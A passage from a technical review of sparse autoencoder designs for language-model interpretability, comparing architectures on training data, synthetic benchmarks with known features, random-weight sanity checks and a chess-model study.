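| 25 million | 0.787 | 0.775 | 0.704 | 0.713 |
| 50 million | 0.797 | 0.805 | 0.715 | 0.731 |
| 500 million | 0.805 | 0.808 | 0.712 | 0.734 |

Probing here uses one latent, and interpretability is the automated score. In Chanin's audit of an SAE for the same layer, the smallest reliable difference was 0.035 for this kind of probing and 0.016 for interpretability. None of the scores at 50 million tokens differs reliably from its counterpart at 500 million. At 5 million, probing is worse than at 500 million with the weaker penalty, and interpretability is worse with the stronger one. So even within one design, the effect of using less data depends on the sparsity setting and the measure.

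Reproducibility improved with more training data for both designs. On Gemma-2-2B, as the data increased from 5 to 50 million tokens, the percentage of latents with a close counterpart in the SAE trained on 500 million tokens rose from 28% to 41% and then 47% for ReLU, and from 2% to 17% and then 29% for BatchTopK. The increase in data changed these percentages about as much as the choice of design did, and the gap between the designs narrowed from 26 points to 18.

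However, that gap may not be due to architecture. The two ReLU SAEs in the table were far less sparse than the BatchTopK SAEs, and the ReLU runs probably shared a seed.

The effect of more data is also hard to separate from that of longer training. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each selected activation only once. With their batch size of 2,048, these can't both be true. If they did use each activation once, the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens had about 2,400 updates instead of 244,000, and training ended before the sparsity penalty finished its 5,000-step warm-up. The 2% match for BatchTopK could then reflect unfinished training as much as a lack of data.

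The choice of training activations can matter as well as their number. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. Farthest-point sampling gave higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons across all designs, models and budgets, but generally made reconstruction worse. It also favours activations with large norms. At 5 million tokens on Gemma-2-2B, the selected activations had norms 29% larger on average than those in the full data, even after extreme values were removed. This changes the distribution that the SAE learns to reconstruct, so a higher interpretability score doesn't mean that the SAE describes ordinary activations better.

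## Tests with known features and with random dictionaries

The retraining experiments couldn't settle whether different designs learn different features, but Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect that they do. In *Projecting Assumptions*, they argue that each encoder can isolate only concepts with a certain arrangement in activation space. Switching designs could therefore reveal some concepts and hide others. They compare this to the 2019 disentanglement results, which imply that a method can succeed only if its inductive biases suit the data.

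### The geometry each encoder assumes

In Hindupur and colleagues' geometric description, ReLU and TopK each replace the vector of pre-activations with the nearest vector in an allowed set. ReLU allows all vectors without negative entries, while TopK allows only those with at most $k$ nonzero entries. JumpReLU combines ReLU with a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones, which switches latents on or off.

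The activation rule determines which inputs activate a latent. A ReLU latent is active when $w \cdot x + b > 0$, so the inputs that activate it lie on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true for JumpReLU, whose threshold only moves the boundary. For TopK, only the order of the pre-activations matters. If the encoder has no bias, multiplying the input by a positive number doesn't change that order, so which latents are active depends only on the input's direction.

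For a latent to respond to one concept and nothing else, the concept has to fit one of these shapes:

| Design | Concepts that one latent can isolate | Can the number of active latents vary? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | those on one side of a flat boundary | yes |
| TopK | those with their own range of directions | no |
| SpaDE | those close to a point | yes |

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE to avoid the limits of the other three. Each latent has a learned point, and its activation depends on the input's distance from that point. The activations are non-negative and sum to 1, but the number that are zero can vary from input to input.

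Suppose three concepts lie at −3, 1 and 3 on a line. A ReLU latent that is active at 1 is also active everywhere to the right or left of 1, so it also responds to one of the other concepts. A TopK SAE without biases activates the same latents at 1 and 3 because both lie in the same direction from zero. A SpaDE latent with its point at 1 can respond to the middle concept alone.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the argument on two-dimensional clusters of points, each standing for a concept. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never exceeded 0.5 on a cluster closer to the origin that no line could separate. TopK did moderately on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both.

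Another experiment used five clusters that spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs could activate more latents for clusters with more dimensions, and reached 80% for nearly all clusters at most settings.

The team found similar patterns in real networks. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, TopK needed a different $k$ to reconstruct each part of speech well. They also trained SAEs with 200 latents on a vision model, using photographs from ten classes. SpaDE had the most class-specific latents, including perfect detectors for four classes (tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump).

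These experiments show that the encoder can determine which concepts get their own latent, but not how often this happens in language models. The team designed the synthetic clusters to violate the encoders' assumptions and considered only concepts that never occur together, whereas a passage of text usually involves many concepts at once. A concept without its own latent may still be present in the SAE. In the example above, one ReLU latent could fire above 0 and another above 2, and the middle concept would be present when only the first fires.

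Earlier results don't support another implication of the argument, that BatchTopK should find different concepts from TopK. The argument implies this because a trained BatchTopK SAE uses one fixed threshold, so its latents have flat boundaries like those of JumpReLU, and the number of active latents can vary. But on GPT-2, BatchTopK and TopK were equally stable, and in the informal comparison on OpenWebText their latents matched about as often as those of two TopK SAEs with different seeds. If the encoder's geometry matters there, its effect is too small for these comparisons to detect.

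### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

Synthetic activations allow a more direct test because researchers can compare each SAE with the features that generated the data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced the data set that Chanin later used to check which benchmark scores track true features. The data set has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. To generate each activation, the program selects features (34 on average), gives each a strength, and adds up their directions, scaled by those strengths.

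The data imitate three properties that researchers expect of language models:

- **Hierarchy:** 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. Each tree has a root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A feature can be present only if its parent is, and siblings never occur together, much as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
- **Correlation:** some features tend to occur together even if they belong to different trees.
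- **Superposition:** a feature's largest overlap with any other has an average cosine similarity of about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

Some features are also far more common than others, as some words are in text. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because researchers assume that real SAEs always have fewer latents than a language model has features.

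Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs (ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit) at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds at each value. Matching pursuit selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution from the input before selecting the next. For ReLU and JumpReLU, an automatic controller adjusted the sparsity penalty during training to reach the intended L0, so the designs were equally sparse.

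Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, both in the direction of their latents (MCC) and in when the latents fired (F1), but they reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs fell in between and performed almost equally, with nearly identical F1 scores at L0 values of 20 and 25.

The best F1 of any design was about 0.88, from Matryoshka, while supervised classifiers trained on the same activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but fire more often when the features were absent. Chanin found that F1 therefore peaked at a particular L0 for most designs, while MCC stayed high as L0 increased further. The best sparsity level thus depends on whether a researcher cares more about recovering the features' directions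 or about latents firing only when their features are present.

Like the 2019 disentanglement study, the experiment compares designs and settings over repeated seeds. On this data, both the design and the L0 affect an SAE's scores much more than the seed does. For most of the SAEs, the standard deviation over five seeds is too small to see on the published plots, while the differences between designs are obvious. One reason the seed has so little effect is that MCC and F1 are averages over thousands of latents, so differences between individual latents largely cancel out.

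Two seeds can get equal scores with different latents. Suppose two runs each have a latent with a similarity of 0.75 to the same true feature. The similarity between the two latents could be from 0.125 to 1, depending on whether their errors point in opposite directions or the same one. If their errors are unrelated, the similarity is $0.75^2$, or about 0.56. In that case, both runs would score 0.75, but the latents wouldn't count as shared at the usual threshold of 0.7.

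Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the properties of the data. When they changed the strength of the correlations or deepened the hierarchy, Matryoshka was still best at matching the true features, and matching pursuit was still best at reconstruction. But when they made the strength of each feature vary much more between inputs, the plain ReLU SAE had the best MCC. They don't know why. This fits the broader claim of Hindupur and colleagues that the best design depends on the data, although their theory doesn't predict this particular result.

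The matching pursuit results show why reconstruction is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found the true features. When the team reduced the number of dimensions so that features overlapped more, the other designs reconstructed less well, but matching pursuit reconstructed better while its MCC and F1 fell. A latent for an absent feature can still reduce the error if its direction overlaps with the part of the input not yet reconstructed. An encoder that chooses latents step by step is better at finding such overlaps than one that chooses them all at once.

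### Another team's results on the same benchmark

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got very different results for some of the same designs. They first used their own synthetic data, which had 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions, with about 20 present on each input. Their SAEs also had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so the width and sparsity matched the data.

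When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained around 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a similarity above 0.8. TopK found 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common.

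Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. Their explanation resembles the uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues used to argue for TopK, which also requires at most $k$ active latents on every input. The result fits less well with the objection that TopK can't adapt to different inputs. The number of features present in this data varied with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and TopK did much better than BatchTopK, which could have varied its number of active latents to match.

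The data are also unusually crowded. With so many features in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a similarity of more than 0.3 to its nearest neighbour, about twice the figure in SynthSAEBench. The features were also independent of one another, with no hierarchy for a Matryoshka SAE to learn. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench. They measured recovery by the average similarity between true features and their closest latents:

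| Design | Similarity, $k = 20$ | Similarity, $k = 100$ | Variance explained, $k = 20$ | Variance explained, $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.947 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.799 | 0.891 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.840 |

The paper doesn't calculate variance shares, but we can calculate them from its eight similarities, which have a mean of 0.488 and a variance of 0.0266. If every SAE scored its design's average (0.735 for TopK, 0.470 for JumpReLU, 0.406 for BatchTopK and 0.342 for Matryoshka), the variance would be 0.0223, so design accounts for 84% of the total. The averages at the two sparsity levels are 0.429 and 0.547, which have a variance of 0.0035, so sparsity accounts for 13%. The remaining 3% is the interaction between design and sparsity.

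This is the largest share for design in any experiment so far, but most of it comes from TopK. Without TopK, the shares are 48% for design, 41% for sparsity and 11% for the interaction. Six random numbers in the same layout would give design an average share of 40%, so the 48% is weak evidence that the other three designs differ at all. The table also has no repeated seeds, so it can't show how design compares with seed.

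The bigger problem is that these results disagree with those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who found that Matryoshka matched the true features best, whereas here it does worst. Chanin later tested a panel of 35 SAEs on the same data, including BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with an L0 of 20, and the MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. In the table, those three architectures have MCCs of 0.322, 0.441 and 0.309.

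Differences in the measure are unlikely to explain the gap. MCC pairs each true feature with only one latent, while Korznikov and colleagues look for the closest match. If they averaged over latents, the same SAE would score at least as high on their measure as on MCC. Averaging over all 16,384 features would give lower scores, because most features would have no latent. But then TopK couldn't have reached 0.825 with a few thousand latents, since one latent can't be close to several nearly perpendicular features.

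Width is harder to rule out. Korznikov and colleagues say they used the same hyperparameters as in their synthetic experiment, which implies 3,200 latents. That is fewer than Chanin's 4,096, but the difference shouldn't lower the average much. But if they used many more latents to match the larger number of features, some latents would have had to learn very rare features, which would lower the average.

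The training recipe is the most likely explanation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adapted theirs to this data set. They set JumpReLU's initial threshold and the width of its window to 1.0, up from 0.001 in the original paper. They also gave Matryoshka a new auxiliary loss that revives dead latents separately at each of its sizes, which improved its scores, especially at low L0, where many of its latents had died. A general recipe might leave many latents dead or barely trained, which would sharply lower the average. Korznikov and colleagues don't report the number of dead latents in this run, so this explanation is untested.

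Whatever the cause, it changed the results about as much as the choice of design did. BatchTopK and Matryoshka each scored at least 0.24 higher in Chanin's panel than in the table at the same L0. In the table, the largest difference between designs at $k = 20$ is 0.335, or 0.132 without TopK. Chanin's panel didn't include TopK, but TopK's score of 0.644 would be unremarkable there. TopK may therefore be a better design, or it may be easier to train without careful tuning. To find out, someone would have to add TopK to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment.

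Shi and colleagues similarly warn about comparing Chanin's figures of 0.56 to 0.79 with the recovery percentages from Korznikov's synthetic data, because the data, designs and matching rules differ. The results still disagree in the SynthSAEBench run, which removes the difference in data.

### SAEs with random parts

True features are unknown in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues asked instead how well an SAE scores when part of it can't learn. They trained three handicapped versions of each design:

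- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, while the SAE learns the decoder and the activation thresholds.

These are the results at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, for SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. The figures are means over three seeds, with standard deviations after the ± sign:

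| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| JumpReLU, fully trained | 0.852 | 0.704 ± 0.031 | 0.843 ± 0.027 | 0.722 ± 0.046 |
| BatchTopK, soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.723 ± 0.031 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| BatchTopK, frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.797 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
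| BatchTopK, frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.731 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

The handicapped SAEs' latents were also easy to describe. The automated interpretability score was 0.88 with a soft-frozen decoder and 0.90 with full training, though this comes from a single run. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on current benchmarks don't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

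The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong. It compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. The frozen decoder came closest on probing but explained only 57% of the variance, while the soft-frozen decoder equalled the trained SAE on RAVEL but did worse on probing. Across two language models, the team's significance tests favoured full training in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With only three seeds per SAE, the tests may have missed real differences in some of the other comparisons.

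The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. If a decoder direction has a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value, 36% of its squared length can still lie perpendicular to that start, so it can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to its start. Among 73,728 random directions, at least one will start slightly closer than perpendicular to any given feature, and it could reach a similarity of about 0.67. That is just below the usual threshold for a shared latent and well above the 0.4 that Leask and colleagues used for Gemma Scope. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of reaching an arbitrary feature exactly, but this doesn't rule out such a partial match.

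Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced the variance explained from 0.785 to 0.691, but one-latent probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and RAVEL from 0.728 to 0.681. The autoencoders therefore keep most of their probing and RAVEL scores even when the decoder can barely change.

The frozen decoder's good probing score is less surprising, because probing depends only on when latents fire, and this SAE has a fully trained encoder. The random directions in its best version also had the same covariance as the activations, so they already pointed towards the directions in which the activations vary most. The frozen encoder is the stricter test for probing and interpretability. It scored 0.083 lower than the fully trained SAE on one-latent probing, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

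A fully random SAE does worse still. Chanin replaced the weights of a Gemma Scope SAE with random ones and adjusted the threshold to keep L0 the same. Scores fell from 0.858 to 0.744 on five-latent probing, from 0.790 to 0.694 on automated interpretability, and from 0.697 to 0.291 on RAVEL. The benchmarks therefore do distinguish a trained SAE from a random one. But random guessing would score 0.5 on probing, so the random SAE kept about two-thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Shi and colleagues also found that dictionaries with frozen random directions do worse than trained ones at controlling a model's behaviour on a specific task through a few latents.

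### Differences between designs against this background

In the table above, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, each trained with several seeds, explain the same share of the variance to three decimal places, and their other scores differ by less than the standard deviation between seeds. Korznikov and colleagues found the same at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The largest difference between the designs was 0.032, for one-latent probing on Llama, where the standard deviations were 0.039 and 0.034.

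The paper doesn't specify what the three seeds changed, but the autoencoders were probably retrained for each one, because the standard deviation for one-latent probing, 0.026, is about three times the evaluation noise that Chanin measured for the same kind of test. If so, the seed matters at least as much as the choice between these two designs for probing and RAVEL. But with three seeds and a standard deviation of 0.03, only a difference of about 0.07 or more would be statistically significant, so the comparison could miss a smaller real advantage for either design.

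Freezing the decoder at random values lowered the one-latent probing score by 0.029, compared with a gap of 0.017 between the two trained designs. A lead of 0.017 therefore can't show that one design has learned better directions, because an SAE with untrained directions scores almost as close. To make such claims more convincing, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and repeating the comparison with several seeds.

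Handicapped TopK SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on Gemma-2-2B, as with the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success on their synthetic data is an artefact of the simplified setup. But if the Gemma benchmarks can't distinguish learned directions from random ones, they also can't show whether TopK learns better directions from real activations. TopK's lead on SynthSAEBench, which has more realistic data, makes the question worth testing further.

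### Chess positions and untrained transformers

Board games offer a middle ground between synthetic data and language models. A transformer trained on lists of chess moves has to keep track of the board to predict legal moves, so researchers know many of the properties it should represent. Shi and colleagues review a 2024 study of this kind. It scored SAEs on coverage, which is how well single latents detect each property, and on board reconstruction, which is how well groups of precise latents predict the position in new games:

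| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs on the trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs on a randomly initialised transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Supervised linear probes on the trained transformer | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The SAEs found much of the information about the board, though less than the supervised probes, and found almost none in a transformer that had never learned chess. Automated interpretability doesn't distinguish trained from untrained models nearly as well, since many latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs for an untrained GPT-2 also scored highly. A test with known targets is therefore a better way to compare designs. However, the scores above cover only the best SAEs, so they don't show how designs differ. The chess study also predates the 2025 paper on Matryoshka SAEs, so it can't show whether that design finds more of the board.

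Even tests with known features need controls. At the transformer's first layer, where probes found little information about the board, SAEs scored 0.52 on board reconstruction. Many pieces remain on their starting squares for much of a game, so a latent can predict them without tracking any moves. When the researchers excluded these pieces, the score fell to 0.01.
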